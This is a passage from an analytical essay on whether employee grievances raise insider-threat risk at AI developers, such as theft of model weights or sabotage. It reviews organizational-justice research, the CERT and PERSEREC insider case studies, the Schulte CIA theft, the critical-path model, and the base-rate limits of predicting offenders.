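A correlation of −0.23 means that differences in perceived fairness account for about 5% of the differences in misconduct. Suppose a company splits its staff into two equal groups by how fair they think it is. If both perceived fairness and misconduct follow a bell curve, about 57% of the group that thinks the company is less fair will have above-average misconduct scores, compared with 43% of the other group. That difference matters to a company with thousands of employees, but there will still be a great deal of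 misconduct in the group that thinks the company is fairer.

An earlier review, *The Role of Justice in Organizations* (Cohen-Charash and Spector, 2001), concluded that counterproductive behavior was mainly related to procedural justice. But it had few studies for several of its estimates, and the larger 2013 review shows hardly any difference between the four kinds of justice. *Justice at the millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) combined 183 studies of justice but grouped theft, revenge, violence and sabotage together in a broad category of "negative reactions", so it is hard to learn anything from it about the most serious acts.

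Correlations also can't establish whether perceived unfairness causes misconduct or the reverse. People who cut corners may call their employer unfair to excuse themselves, and managers may treat people worse for misbehaving. Experiments such as Greenberg's can settle this, but Cohen-Charash and Spector found that laboratory and field studies did not always agree.

### Stealing a supervisor's password

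Misuse of computer access is much closer to what an AI developer fears than tool theft or long coffee breaks. In *Examining employee computer abuse intentions*, Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2016) surveyed 968 full-time workers in the United States who used computers at work and were eligible for raises. Each read four short stories about an employee of a large financial institution who steals a supervisor's password to look at the evaluations of everyone in the department, then said how likely they would be to do the same.

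Willison and colleagues varied whether the company in each story had distributed rewards unfairly, used an unfair procedure, or done nothing wrong. The employee had either no excuse for the theft or one of three: nobody would get hurt, the company deserved it, or past good behavior made up for it. The stories also differed in how likely the company was to punish the theft and how severe the punishment would be.

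When Willison and colleagues looked only at unfairness, unfair procedures and unfair rewards both increased people's stated willingness to steal the password. Once they also accounted for excuses and punishment, only unfair procedures had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that employees care more about unfair procedures than about unfair rewards, but their figures don't really support this. The estimated effect of unfair rewards was 0.116 in both analyses, and lost significance only because the second estimate was less precise. The effect of unfair procedures was 0.150, which is not much larger.

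A high chance of punishment reduced the effect of procedural unfairness, but severe punishment reduced it no more than mild punishment did. Two of the excuses increased the effect: that the company deserved the misconduct, and that past good behavior made up for it.

All these effects are small. The average answer was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an unfair procedure raised it by about 0.15 points. Willison and colleagues calculated that all the factors together changed willingness by 5.8% of the scale, which they took to run from 3 to 15. But the baseline in their model is about 2.5, which is below the minimum of that scale, so the estimates are probably on the 1-to-5 scale. That would make the combined effect closer to 17%.

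About 53% of respondents admitted to at least some chance of stealing the password, but answering a question about an imaginary employee carries no risk. Willison and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how far intentions turn into behavior. The comparison with fair treatment may also be unreliable. Their expert reviewers removed 12 of the 48 possible stories as unrealistic, including one in which the employee stole the password without having suffered any injustice, although real employees also snoop out of curiosity.

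Willison and colleagues did not test disrespectful treatment in their experiment because they regarded it as following a dispute over rewards or procedures. This view is questionable, since Colquitt and colleagues found that interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) has about the same relationship with misconduct as other kinds of justice. Disrespect could plausibly lead to computer abuse by making people hostile, but the better evidence on disrespect, such as the accounts Ambrose and colleagues analyzed, concerns sabotage in general.

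### From missing tools to stolen weights

None of these studies observed anyone taking an employer's most valuable secrets. Surveys are unlikely to capture such thefts because they are so rare. If one person in 10,000 committed such a theft each year, the 6,455 people included in the procedural justice figure would commit fewer than one a year on average. Even if grievance made theft ten times as likely, studies of that size would probably not detect the increase.

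There are several reasons to doubt that the pattern for minor misconduct holds for someone who copies a frontier model. The worst offender in a factory survey may be someone who breaks a machine and takes tools home. If the pattern did extend to the gravest acts, with a correlation of −0.23 and both perceived fairness and misconduct normally distributed, the 10% of employees who feel least fairly treated would include about a quarter of the worst 1% of offenders. Their risk of being in that 1% would be roughly three times everyone else's.

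One difference between factory theft and stealing model weights is the effort involved. A factory worker can pocket a tool in a moment of anger, but someone who wants the weights usually has to get around access limits, move terabytes without setting off an alarm and find somewhere to run the model, so the anger has to last. In Greenberg's factories, theft returned to normal after the company restored pay. A grievance that fades in ten weeks could lead to a lot of petty theft but be too brief for a carefully planned theft of weights. Leaking to a journalist takes much less planning, as does sabotage by someone who already has permission to edit the training code.

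Equity theory also predicts that people steal in proportion to what they feel they are owed. An engineer who feels underpaid by $100,000 might pad expenses, work less or take a laptop. Stealing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would take far more than the engineer feels owed. Revenge and greed have no such limit. According to strategy+business, research findings on wages and theft in ordinary shops and restaurants do not apply to casinos and jewelry stores, where a single theft can be very lucrative. Model weights are more like jewelry in this respect, at least for a thief who can find a buyer.

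AI researchers also have alternatives that factory workers often lack. Skarlicki and Folger reasoned that people with little power retaliate indirectly because confronting the boss is dangerous. A researcher with several job offers can complain openly or leave. Nearly a quarter of the workers at Plant B quit within ten weeks, and sought-after researchers could presumably do so more easily. These options may make theft less likely, but a researcher who joins a competitor takes along whatever they have memorized. Researchers also have more to lose, since a conviction could end a very lucrative career.

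Some of these findings probably apply at frontier AI developers too. High pay does not make people indifferent to fairness. Respectful explanations have had benefits among factory workers and students, and I see no good reason why engineers would be different.

The findings also apply fairly directly to lesser harms at an AI developer, such as snooping in colleagues' files, ignoring tedious security rules or passing on an embarrassing document. Unfair treatment probably makes these somewhat more common.

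Lesser harms can also make more serious ones easier. A supervisor's password may give access to much more than performance reviews, and an employee who stops following security rules makes it easier for an outsider to steal. This research supports, at most, the claim that grievance could plausibly raise the risk of deliberate weight theft by an unknown amount. Case files on insiders who committed serious acts provide more direct evidence, but they leave out aggrieved employees who did nothing.

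## How often grievance appears in documented insider cases

Researchers in the United States and Britain have compiled files on hundreds of insiders caught sabotaging computers, stealing company secrets or spying. The share with a grievance ranges from about five in six among saboteurs to one in ten among one type of thief. Some of that variation reflects real differences between types of insider, and some comes from how the researchers chose their cases and coded motives.

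### Computer sabotage

The highest figures come from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, all at organizations in sectors that the government considers critical, such as banking and telecommunications. The researchers took cases from news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations. They traced each case back from the damage to the moment the insider first thought of causing it. They read investigative and court records, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and answered several hundred questions about the insider and the attack.

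*Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005) reports that 85% of the insiders it examined had a grievance before the incident. In 92% of those cases, or about 78% of all the insiders, the grievance was about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents. A specific event or series of events triggered 92% of the attacks, most often the loss of a job (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) or a demotion or transfer (13%). Other people saw only 57% of the insiders as disgruntled, so some of those with a grievance probably hid it.

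The selection rules explain part of this result. Keeney and colleagues included only incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to harm the organization or a particular person, and excluded those in which the main aim was money or information. People who set out to hurt an employer for no profit are usually angry about something, so the figure for revenge can't be applied to insiders in general.

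Some of these grievances may have had little to do with unfair treatment. In one case, a graphic artist vandalized his company's website on the day the president told him he would be suspended for absenteeism. In another, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer resented his shrinking role in a network he had built alone. He moved the company's manufacturing software onto a single server, bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes, and planted a "logic bomb", code set to destroy data later. After the company fired him, with good reason, for abusing his coworkers, the bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The damage exceeded $10 million, and the company laid off some 80 people. Keeney and colleagues recorded whether a grievance existed, without judging whether it was justified, so we can't tell from their study how many of these attacks fairer treatment would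 have prevented.

Most of the saboteurs (59%) no longer worked for the organization when they attacked it, and only 43% of all the insiders still had authorized access. The others got in through accounts nobody had closed, colleagues' passwords, or secret accounts of their own.

### How punishment can feed a grievance

CERT went on to study how a grievance turns into an attack. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, chose the 30 of the 49 cases that had enough information and drew up a model of how events in them led to one another:

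1. An employee enjoys some freedom or status, such as sole control of a network. If managers are lax, each expectation they satisfy encourages a larger one.
2. Something takes the privilege away, perhaps a new supervisor or a missed promotion. The employee becomes disgruntled.
3. The disgruntlement starts to show, for example in arguments, absences or poor work.
4. Managers punish the behavior. This may stop it, but it may also make the employee more disgruntled, which leads to worse behavior and further punishment.
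5. The employee prepares an attack, often by creating hidden ways into the system. These make later preparations harder to detect.

The loop occurs in the fourth step, where the same punishment can calm one employee but provoke another. Moore and colleagues thought the outcome depended largely on the employee's "personal predispositions", which included mental health problems, poor social skills and a history of breaking rules.

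*Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)* (Cappelli, Desai and colleagues, 2006) uses a typical case invented for training, because the real files were too sensitive. Ian Archer is the only system administrator at a small, relaxed computer company. As the company grows, it hires a lead administrator above him, who restricts everyone's privileges. Archer harasses his colleagues and stalls important projects, and managers respond with a performance improvement plan. Archer feels provoked by the punishments, which his managers think aren't working. In the timeline in *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006), he creates a secret account, loses his job, logs in with a coworker's password and plants a logic bomb.

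Moore and colleagues also described a "trust trap". Managers who trust their staff monitor them less, so they discover fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm that their trust was justified.

The model is plausible, and it fits the experiments in which people reacted worst to a loss when the procedure behind it seemed unfair. The accompanying percentages are much less informative than they look. All 30 insiders had "unmet expectations", and 97% had experienced a stressful event. But unmet expectations included limits on internet use and poor relations with coworkers, and stressful events included divorce and a death in the family. Most people who have worked anywhere for several years would meet both definitions. The data were also incomplete, and in the 2006 presentation the 100% figure for unmet expectations was based on only 25 cases. Moore and colleagues cautioned that their findings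 could not be generalized with confidence. They had no files on people who were demoted and reprimanded, as Archer was, but then simply found another job.

### Fraud and the theft of company secrets

The Secret Service and CERT used the same method on a different set of crimes in *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), which covers 23 incidents in banking and finance involving 26 insiders. Fifteen of the incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage. Financial gain motivated 81% of the insiders and revenge motivated 23%, or about six people. The four sabotage incidents may account for most of those six.

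One of these saboteurs had recently quit an international financial company in a dispute over the size of his annual bonus. In March 2002 his logic bomb deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, which cost the company about $3 million to repair. This is the clearest example in the CERT studies of a pay grievance leading to serious damage. The largest loss in the same collection was caused by a currency trader who lost his bank more than $600 million. He had falsified records to look like a star, not out of resentment, and he collected large bonuses for several years.

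CERT later collected 48 cases of intellectual property theft that had been prosecuted in American courts. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) found signs of job dissatisfaction in 23% of the cases. They identified two types of thief from their discussions of the case files.

The "entitled independent" (27 cases) acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. Many of these thieves had helped develop what they stole, or worked with it every day, and felt that it belonged to them. Praise can strengthen this feeling. One of the researchers met an employee at serious risk of stealing whose employer had told him that his work had saved "millions of dollars". A third of the entitled independents had expressed dissatisfaction, typically because the company had refused them a raise, a promotion or a move.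 One who didn't get a raise stole the client database and threatened to put the company out of business. But 37% took information without a specific plan, in case they ever needed it.

Entitlement is easy to confuse with grievance because both involve a belief about what one deserves. An entitled engineer may think of the code as his own without resenting the company, and treating him more generously might not change that belief.

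The "ambitious leader" (21 cases) recruits other insiders, or steals on behalf of a competitor or a foreign government. Only two of these cases (10%) showed signs of dissatisfaction, the lowest share of any group. The motive was usually a promised reward or loyalty to another country. In 52% of the cases, the main thief had access to only part of the information and had to get the rest another way, often by recruiting colleagues. All 12 thefts that benefited a foreign company or government were of this type, and their average financial impact was more than four times that of domestic thefts.

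CERT's researchers found one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case but no single pattern that covered the theft cases, according to an extract from CERT's book on insider threats published by InformIT. Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *The prince of insiders*, that insiders come to steal intellectual property by several routes.

### Spies and British insiders

Espionage collections are larger and cover a longer period. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department body, has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. Herbig used it to analyze 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), up from 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008). Most had passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government, but the later cases also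 include leaks to the press, export violations and economic espionage. Coders worked from published sources and ranked each person's motives when there were several.

Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment about one's treatment, usually at work. It was a motive for 59 of the 209 people (28%), and the only or main motive for 27 (13%). Money was the only or main motive for 102 people (49%), and divided loyalties for 52 (25%). The share of people with disgruntlement among their motives changed little over time, from 25% of those who began spying before 1980 to 30% of those who began in 1990 or later.

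Taylor and Snow had reached a similar conclusion in *Cold War Spies*, where they classified money as the primary motive in 55.4% of 139 American cases, with disgruntlement as a separate category. A newer PERSEREC collection, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), covers Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017.

The *Insider Data Collection Study*, published in 2013 by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, covered more than 120 cases from public and private employers in the United Kingdom. The main motive was financial gain in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. Few of these insiders were saboteurs. Nearly half had disclosed sensitive information, and most of the rest had corrupted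 an internal process, for example to commit fraud. CPNI's separate guidance, *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, lists sabotage as one of five common kinds of computer misuse, alongside fraud, illicit lookups of information, removing sensitive information and helping outsiders to break in.

| Collection | Cases | How the researchers chose them | Main acts | Grievance, revenge or a prior event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
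| Keeney and colleagues | 49 incidents, 1996–2002 | News, court and Secret Service files; harm had to be the main goal | Computer sabotage | 85% had a grievance; 84% wanted revenge; 92% followed a triggering event |
| Moore and colleagues (2008) | 30 incidents | Those of the 49 with enough information | Computer sabotage | 100% had unmet expectations; 97% had a stressful event |
| Randazzo and colleagues | 23 incidents, 26 insiders | Same sources, banking and finance only | Mostly fraud | 23% wanted revenge; 19% seemed disgruntled |
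| Moore and colleagues (2011) | 48 incidents | Prosecutions in US courts | Theft of intellectual property | 23% showed dissatisfaction (entitled independents 33%, ambitious leaders 10%) |
| Herbig | 209 people, 1947–2015 | Published sources | Espionage and related offenses | Disgruntlement was the main motive for 13% and one motive for 28% |
| CPNI | More than 120 | British public and private employers | Disclosure, corrupted processes | Revenge was the main motive for 6% |

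The table broadly supports the expectation that grievance is the main factor in sabotage and plays a smaller part in theft for money, a new job or another country. The gap is probably narrower than the table makes it look, because the columns measure different things. Studies that count any grievance will find more of it than studies that count only visible dissatisfaction or a main motive. The closest comparison is between the 57% of saboteurs who seemed disgruntled to others and the 23% of intellectual-property thieves who showed signs of dissatisfaction. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 85% and 23%.

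The figure for banking is even less reliable, because Randazzo and colleagues gave two numbers that can't both be right. They reported that 19% of their insiders seemed disgruntled, which would be five of 26, but their footnote gives nine of the 16 insiders for whom they had information, or 56%. If the footnote is correct, these insiders, most of whom committed fraud, seemed disgruntled about as often as saboteurs did.

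### Why the percentages do not measure risk

None of these studies has a comparison group of similar employees who did nothing. Without one, we can't work out how much a grievance raises the risk. Let *s* be the share of offenders who had a grievance, and *p* the share of comparable employees who had one. Then

risk with a grievance ÷ risk without one = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of saboteurs had a grievance, but nobody measured how common grievances were among similar employees. If 20% of those employees had one, people with a grievance would be about 23 times as likely to commit sabotage as people without one. If half had one, they would be 5.7 times as likely, and if 85% did, the risk would be the same for both groups.

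By the same reasoning, dissatisfaction can make theft considerably more likely even if most thieves are content. Only 23% of the intellectual-property thieves showed dissatisfaction, but if 10% of comparable employees did, dissatisfied employees would have been 2.7 times as likely to steal as the rest.

The collections also include only people who were caught. Sabotage is usually noticed because files vanish or a website changes, and employers naturally suspect anyone who left angry. In Keeney and colleagues' cases, 58% of the insiders had told others about negative feelings, grievances or a wish to do harm. Saboteurs who kept quiet may have escaped detection, which would inflate the share with grievances. Theft can be harder to notice because it can leave the original files in place. Employers in the intellectual-property cases sometimes learned of it only when a rival product appeared,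 so a thief who discreetly sold secrets to a foreign government might never appear in the collections. Companies also keep some incidents private out of embarrassment.

Coding motives after the fact adds further errors. The coders knew how each case ended, so an argument they would overlook in an ordinary personnel file looks significant in a saboteur's. Keeney and colleagues interviewed only one of their 49 insiders, so they inferred most motives from records and what other people said. Herbig notes that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and she calls the ranking of motives subjective. Even a financial motive can be hard to classify. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, later explained that he had wanted the money less for what it could buy than because it showed he was not a failure, which a coder could reasonably classify as either greed or wounded pride.

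The CERT studies overlap. The 30 sabotage cases come from the 49, which probably include the four sabotage incidents from the banking report. Later authors who cite all three studies for the role of disgruntlement are therefore largely relying on the same insiders.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

The theft of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016 fits parts of both patterns. The target was valuable software, but the events leading up to the theft closely resemble CERT's model of sabotage.

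Joshua Schulte was a software developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, where he wrote programs for hacking foreign targets' computers. In 2015 he fell out with another developer in his group. The quarrel escalated until Schulte told the agency that the man had threatened to kill him, and in March 2016 he sought a protective order in a Virginia court. Managers moved the two to different branches. Schulte thought the agency had failed to take the threat seriously and was punishing him for reporting it.

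Because of the move, Schulte lost control of a project he had worked on. He was also an administrator of the developers' network, and in April he used those powers to restore his access. Managers discovered this, warned him, and ordered administrator rights transferred from the developers to another division. But according to prosecutors, he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On the evening of April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges. He copied the backups of the group's entire archive, returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

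Schulte left the CIA that November, still complaining in writing about its management. The agency did not learn of the loss until March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files as "Vault 7". His first trial ended in 2020 with the jury deadlocked on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse material.

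Each step of the CERT model is recognizable in Schulte's case. An employee loses status and control, managers respond to his behavior with restrictions, he sees the restrictions as further injustice, and he keeps a hidden way into the system. Prosecutors argued that Schulte acted out of spite. He denied the theft, and the jury could convict him without deciding why he did it. A researcher who coded the motive as revenge would be relying mainly on the prosecution's account.

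It is also unclear what fairer treatment would have looked like. Separating two employees who could not work together was reasonable, though the managers might have investigated the alleged threat more visibly or explained the move better. It was also reasonable to take administrator rights away from someone who had just misused them. The managers' worst mistake was to restrict his access but leave him a way around the restriction, which gave him both a new reason for anger and the means to act on it.

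The CIA's task force, in an October 2017 report made public in 2020, mostly blamed weak security. It called the center's everyday practices "woefully lax". Developers shared administrator passwords, controls on removable drives were ineffective, and old data remained available to users indefinitely. The center had concentrated on building cyber weapons and neglected to protect them. Because the system did not monitor users properly, the task force could only estimate that the loss was between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept them secret, the agency might still not have known.

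The task force also faulted the agency for not acting in a coordinated way on warning signs about people with access to secrets. Several people knew about parts of Schulte's conflict with his managers, but nobody connected it to the network access he still had. His grievance explains why he in particular might have wanted to take the archive, but weak controls let him do it, and they would have let a colleague who wanted money do it just as easily.

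### Which pattern the theft of model weights resembles

How often grievance would play a part in the theft of model weights depends on what the thief wants to do with them. Someone who takes weights to sell them, start a company or help a foreign government resembles the intellectual-property thieves and spies in the documented cases. Judging by those cases, visible resentment might play a part in between a tenth and a third of such thefts. It would be least likely in thefts for a foreign state, which are the most damaging.

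The conditions for entitlement also exist at AI developers, where researchers spend years on a model and hear from their employers how valuable their work is. Among the 48 intellectual-property thefts, 79% of the thieves took information from their own area of responsibility, nearly three-quarters still had authorized access, and 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing business. An engineer leaving for a rival on good terms may therefore deserve as much attention as one leaving angry.

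A new employer can quietly use a customer list or a training method, but would find a stolen frontier model much harder to explain. An employee who is simply changing jobs therefore has more reason to take code, research notes and whatever they can remember than weights. That would leave the weights mainly to people with a foreign buyer or state behind them, and to people who want to harm the company or make the model public.

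An insider who published the weights out of spite, or who committed sabotage by corrupting a training run or deleting a model, would look more like Schulte, and grievance would matter much more. A developer that worries about sabotage and vengeful leaks therefore has more to gain from treating its staff well than one that worries mostly about foreign intelligence services, which should expect relatively little benefit. These inferences come from cases at banks, manufacturers and government agencies, mostly from several decades ago, and too few cases are known at AI companies to test them.

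## Grievance as a warning sign and as a cause

Case files can show how many offenders had a grievance, but employers want to know which aggrieved employee will offend, or whether fewer employees would offend if fewer had grievances. The same figures can make grievance look almost useless for identifying an offender but very promising as a target for prevention.

### The critical path

The best-known attempt to turn case files into a warning system is the "critical path", which Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described in a CIA journal. They drew on cases of espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence. One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army private who gave WikiLeaks an enormous store of classified files in 2010. The path has four steps:

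1. The employee arrives with personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people who might want the employer's secrets. Manning had long-standing connections with hackers.
2. Stressors at work, at home or in the employee's finances put pressure on these weaknesses. Manning had lost jobs and then had problems in the Army.
3. The strain shows in concerning behaviors, such as arguments, absences or security violations. The Army reprimanded Manning for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube, and she reacted violently to performance counseling.
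4. The organization responds badly, by ignoring the behavior, investigating it poorly or overreacting. The Army demoted Manning and took away her weapon, but left her access to classified files.

Grievance can appear at several steps rather than having one of its own. Unfair treatment can be a stressor, an angry email can be a concerning behavior, and a humiliating dismissal can be a bad response by the employer. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and launched hacking attacks on the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him abruptly, rudely and angrily.

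CERT's model of sabotage has a similar loop, in which punishment can make a resentful employee worse. The critical path puts more weight on the employee's character. Shaw and Sellers state that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This claim is hard to reconcile with Greenberg's findings, at least for petty theft, since many of his office workers were willing to take a little money despite an ordinary sense of duty.

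Shaw (2024) extended the model further in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, adding mergers, layoffs, changes of leadership and events that affect whole communities, such as the pandemic, to the list of stressors. Additions like these make the model fit more offenders, but also more people who never offend.

### Evidence for the sequence

Shaw and Sellers claim that risk rises as these factors accumulate, and that the factors appear in roughly the order of the four steps. Their evidence for the order is an unpublished manuscript from 2010, and later in the same article they list the order as a hypothesis for researchers to test. They also cite the manuscript for two figures: 78% of insiders had at least one negative experience at work, such as a poor review or a stressful environment, before contacting a foreign government, and 92% had one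 before handing over secrets. Like the "unmet expectations" in CERT's files, such experiences are too common to mean much. The percentage also could not have fallen between the first contact and the handover, because anyone counted at the first contact is still counted at the handover.

The US Defense Department considered screening job applicants for predispositions, the first step of the critical path. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, reviewed the research for the department and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks. However, psychological data on offenders were rare, often collected after the fact, and drawn largely from individual cases. They expected any one trait to have a small effect. They advised against screening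 everyone, partly because 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers on such tests. In the preface, Eric Lang, the director of PERSEREC, called the critical path "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model".

MITRE, an American nonprofit that researches insider threats for government and industry, is more critical, saying that the critical path cannot predict or detect malicious insiders or produce risk scores, and that nobody has validated it for these purposes. Shaw nevertheless describes two tools that score people on it, one taking about two hours per case and the other 20 minutes. Their scores correlate closely, which suggests that the shorter tool is a good substitute for the longer one, but not that either predicts an offense. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Shaw helped develop the tools and MITRE is building its own framework.

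### How likely an aggrieved employee is to offend

A hypothetical example shows why prediction is so hard. Suppose 5,000 people at several AI developers have access to model weights, and five of them, or one in 1,000, will commit a serious offense. Suppose 20% of all staff have a grievance, but 80% of offenders do, close to the share Keeney and colleagues found among saboteurs.

| | Offenders | Others | Total | Rate of offending |
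|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved | 4 | 996 | 1,000 | 1 in 250 (0.4%) |
| Not aggrieved | 1 | 3,999 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 (0.025%) |

Learning that someone has a grievance quadruples the estimated chance that they will offend, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, but they are still very unlikely to do so. An employer that flagged everyone with a grievance would flag 249 innocent people for every offender and miss one offender in five.

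Offenders are so rare (the base rate is so low) that even an implausibly good test would flag mostly innocent people. Lang (2022), in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, notes that the United States has convicted just over 200 spies since the Second World War, out of more than 20 million people with security clearances. A test that caught 99% of 200 spies and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 198 spies and about 200,000 innocent people. Lang concludes that a valid and reliable predictive model of such rare events is "statistically not viable". Some spies were surely never caught, but for half of the people flagged to be guilty, there would have to be about a thousand times as many spies as were convicted.

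### How much harm fewer grievances might prevent

The same table looks much more encouraging for prevention. Aggrieved employees offend at 16 times the rate of the others (1 in 250 compared with 1 in 4,000). If grievance causes all of that difference, removing every grievance would bring the 1,000 aggrieved people down to the lower rate. The expected number of offenders among them would fall from 4 to 0.25, and the total would fall from 5 to 1.25, a reduction of 75%.

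More generally, if *s* is the share of offenders with a grievance and *p* is the share of all staff with one, then

share of offenses prevented = (*s* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

which here is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 75%.

The result depends heavily on the type of offense. Of the intellectual-property thieves in CERT's files, 23% showed dissatisfaction. If 10% of comparable employees also showed it, removing all visible dissatisfaction would prevent about 14% of such thefts, even if dissatisfaction caused the whole difference between the two groups.

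No employer can remove every grievance. Removing half of them at random would bring half the benefit of removing them all. But the grievances that are easiest to remove probably belong to reasonable people, whom a good explanation or a corrected bonus would satisfy, so removing those may help less. The administrator who resented losing sole control of a defense manufacturer's network would probably have been much harder to satisfy.

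### When something else causes both

The 75% figure does not hold if some third factor makes people both more aggrieved and more likely to offend. Narcissism is one plausible factor. Baweja and colleagues describe narcissistic people as entitled, sensitive to criticism and inclined to think that rules don't apply to them. Such people would develop grievances easily and find it easier to justify stealing.

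Suppose 500 of the 5,000 employees are like this, 400 of the 500 have a grievance, and all five offenders are among them.

| | People | Offenders | Rate of offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic and aggrieved | 400 | 4 | 1 in 100 |
| Narcissistic, not aggrieved | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Others, aggrieved | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, not aggrieved | 3,900 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, so aggrieved employees still offend at 16 times the rate of the rest. But only narcissistic employees offend, and they do so at the same rate whether or not they have a grievance. Removing every grievance would therefore prevent no offenses. An employer that knew only who had a grievance and who had offended could not tell this situation from one in which grievance caused most of the harm.

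The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a grievance doubles a person's risk, and other factors explain the rest of the gap, removing all grievances would prevent half of the offenses by aggrieved people, which is two of the five offenses in total, or 40%. So prevention can be worthwhile even if the effect of grievance isn't large, provided that most offenders are aggrieved. Greenberg's factory study is a good reason to think that grievance does raise the risk, at least for petty theft.

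Lang also reports that all but one of the convicted spies appear to have joined the government without intending to harm it. Some changed after they were hired because of debt or a divided loyalty, but the employer's behavior could also have mattered.

An employer that watches 1,000 people because they are aggrieved also puts 996 innocent people under suspicion, and some of them may resent it. The employer can correct an unfair bonus or explain its promotions better without knowing who the four offenders are, and the other 996 people benefit too. On these numbers, an employer has little reason to watch someone because they are aggrieved, but it may have a strong reason to fix the conditions that people are aggrieved about.

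### Combining warning signs

Supporters of early warning can reply that nobody should flag people for grievance alone. Shaw and Sellers suggest scoring each factor on the path and adding up the scores. Combining signs can help a lot. Suppose half of offenders copy unusual amounts of data, but only 1% of other people do. Among the 1,000 aggrieved employees, the employer would then flag two offenders and about ten innocent people, and miss the other three offenders. About one in six of the people flagged would be guilty.

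This assumes that innocent people with a grievance copy data no more often than anyone else. But many of them may be about to leave, and people often copy files when they change jobs. If 5% of them copied unusual amounts of data, the employer would flag about 50 of them along with the two offenders, so one in 26 of the people flagged would be an offender. If the employer instead flagged everyone who copied unusual amounts, with or without a grievance, one in 37 would be an offender, so knowing about the grievances would add little.

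A sign is useful only if it is much rarer among innocent employees than among offenders. MITRE uses "characteristic" for a trait that many offenders share, and "indicator" only for one that a comparison with the wider workforce has shown to set offenders apart. MITRE considers heavy drinking and narcissism too common among other people to be useful, though they may be common among offenders too. *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics* (Liang, Biros and Luse, 2016) used text mining to look for characteristics that 133 real offenders had in common. By MITRE's standard, such characteristics would still have to be compared with the wider workforce before they could count as indicators.

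In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) measured how common anger is in ordinary office email. They scored a random sample of messages from the energy company Enron for negative feeling and for signs of insider risk. About 20% of the emails were mildly negative, and fewer than 1% were more strongly negative. Every email with signs of risk was also negative, but only 16.3% of the negative emails had signs of risk.

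The risk scale is a weak substitute for actual offenses. It counts blame, feelings of victimization and complaints of injustice, so some of its overlap with negative feeling is built in. It distinguished messages by known insiders from the Enron sample, but that does not show it could pick out a future offender among angry colleagues. Shaw and colleagues also cite a distinction between "howlers", who complain and make threats, and "hunters", who plan quietly and may be more dangerous, so software that searches for anger will mostly find howlers.

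Warning signs in people's computer activity have more experimental support. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) combines two experiments in which a total of 300 employees searched for and collected sensitive information on a live corporate network. Malicious participants searched differently from those doing the same task as part of their job. MITRE then tested nearly six million sequences of activities and found only 13 that might help to identify the malicious participants. With so many sequences tested, some of those 13 could be due to chance. MITRE recommended looking for risky activities that occur together, whatever their order.

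This result does not refute the critical path, whose steps can take years. The experiments tested how people collect information, not why they do it, so the result is not evidence about grievance either.

MITRE reports that clusters of indicators for remote workers have "exceedingly low false positive and miss rates" compared with single indicators, but gives no figures. The figures matter because, among the 5,000 employees in the example, a system that caught all five offenders could wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of the others if at least half of its flags were to be correct. MITRE also applies machine-learning methods, such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), to real case files. MITRE (2026) still listed both its framework based on industry cases and its guidance on thresholds to reduce false alarms as "coming soon".

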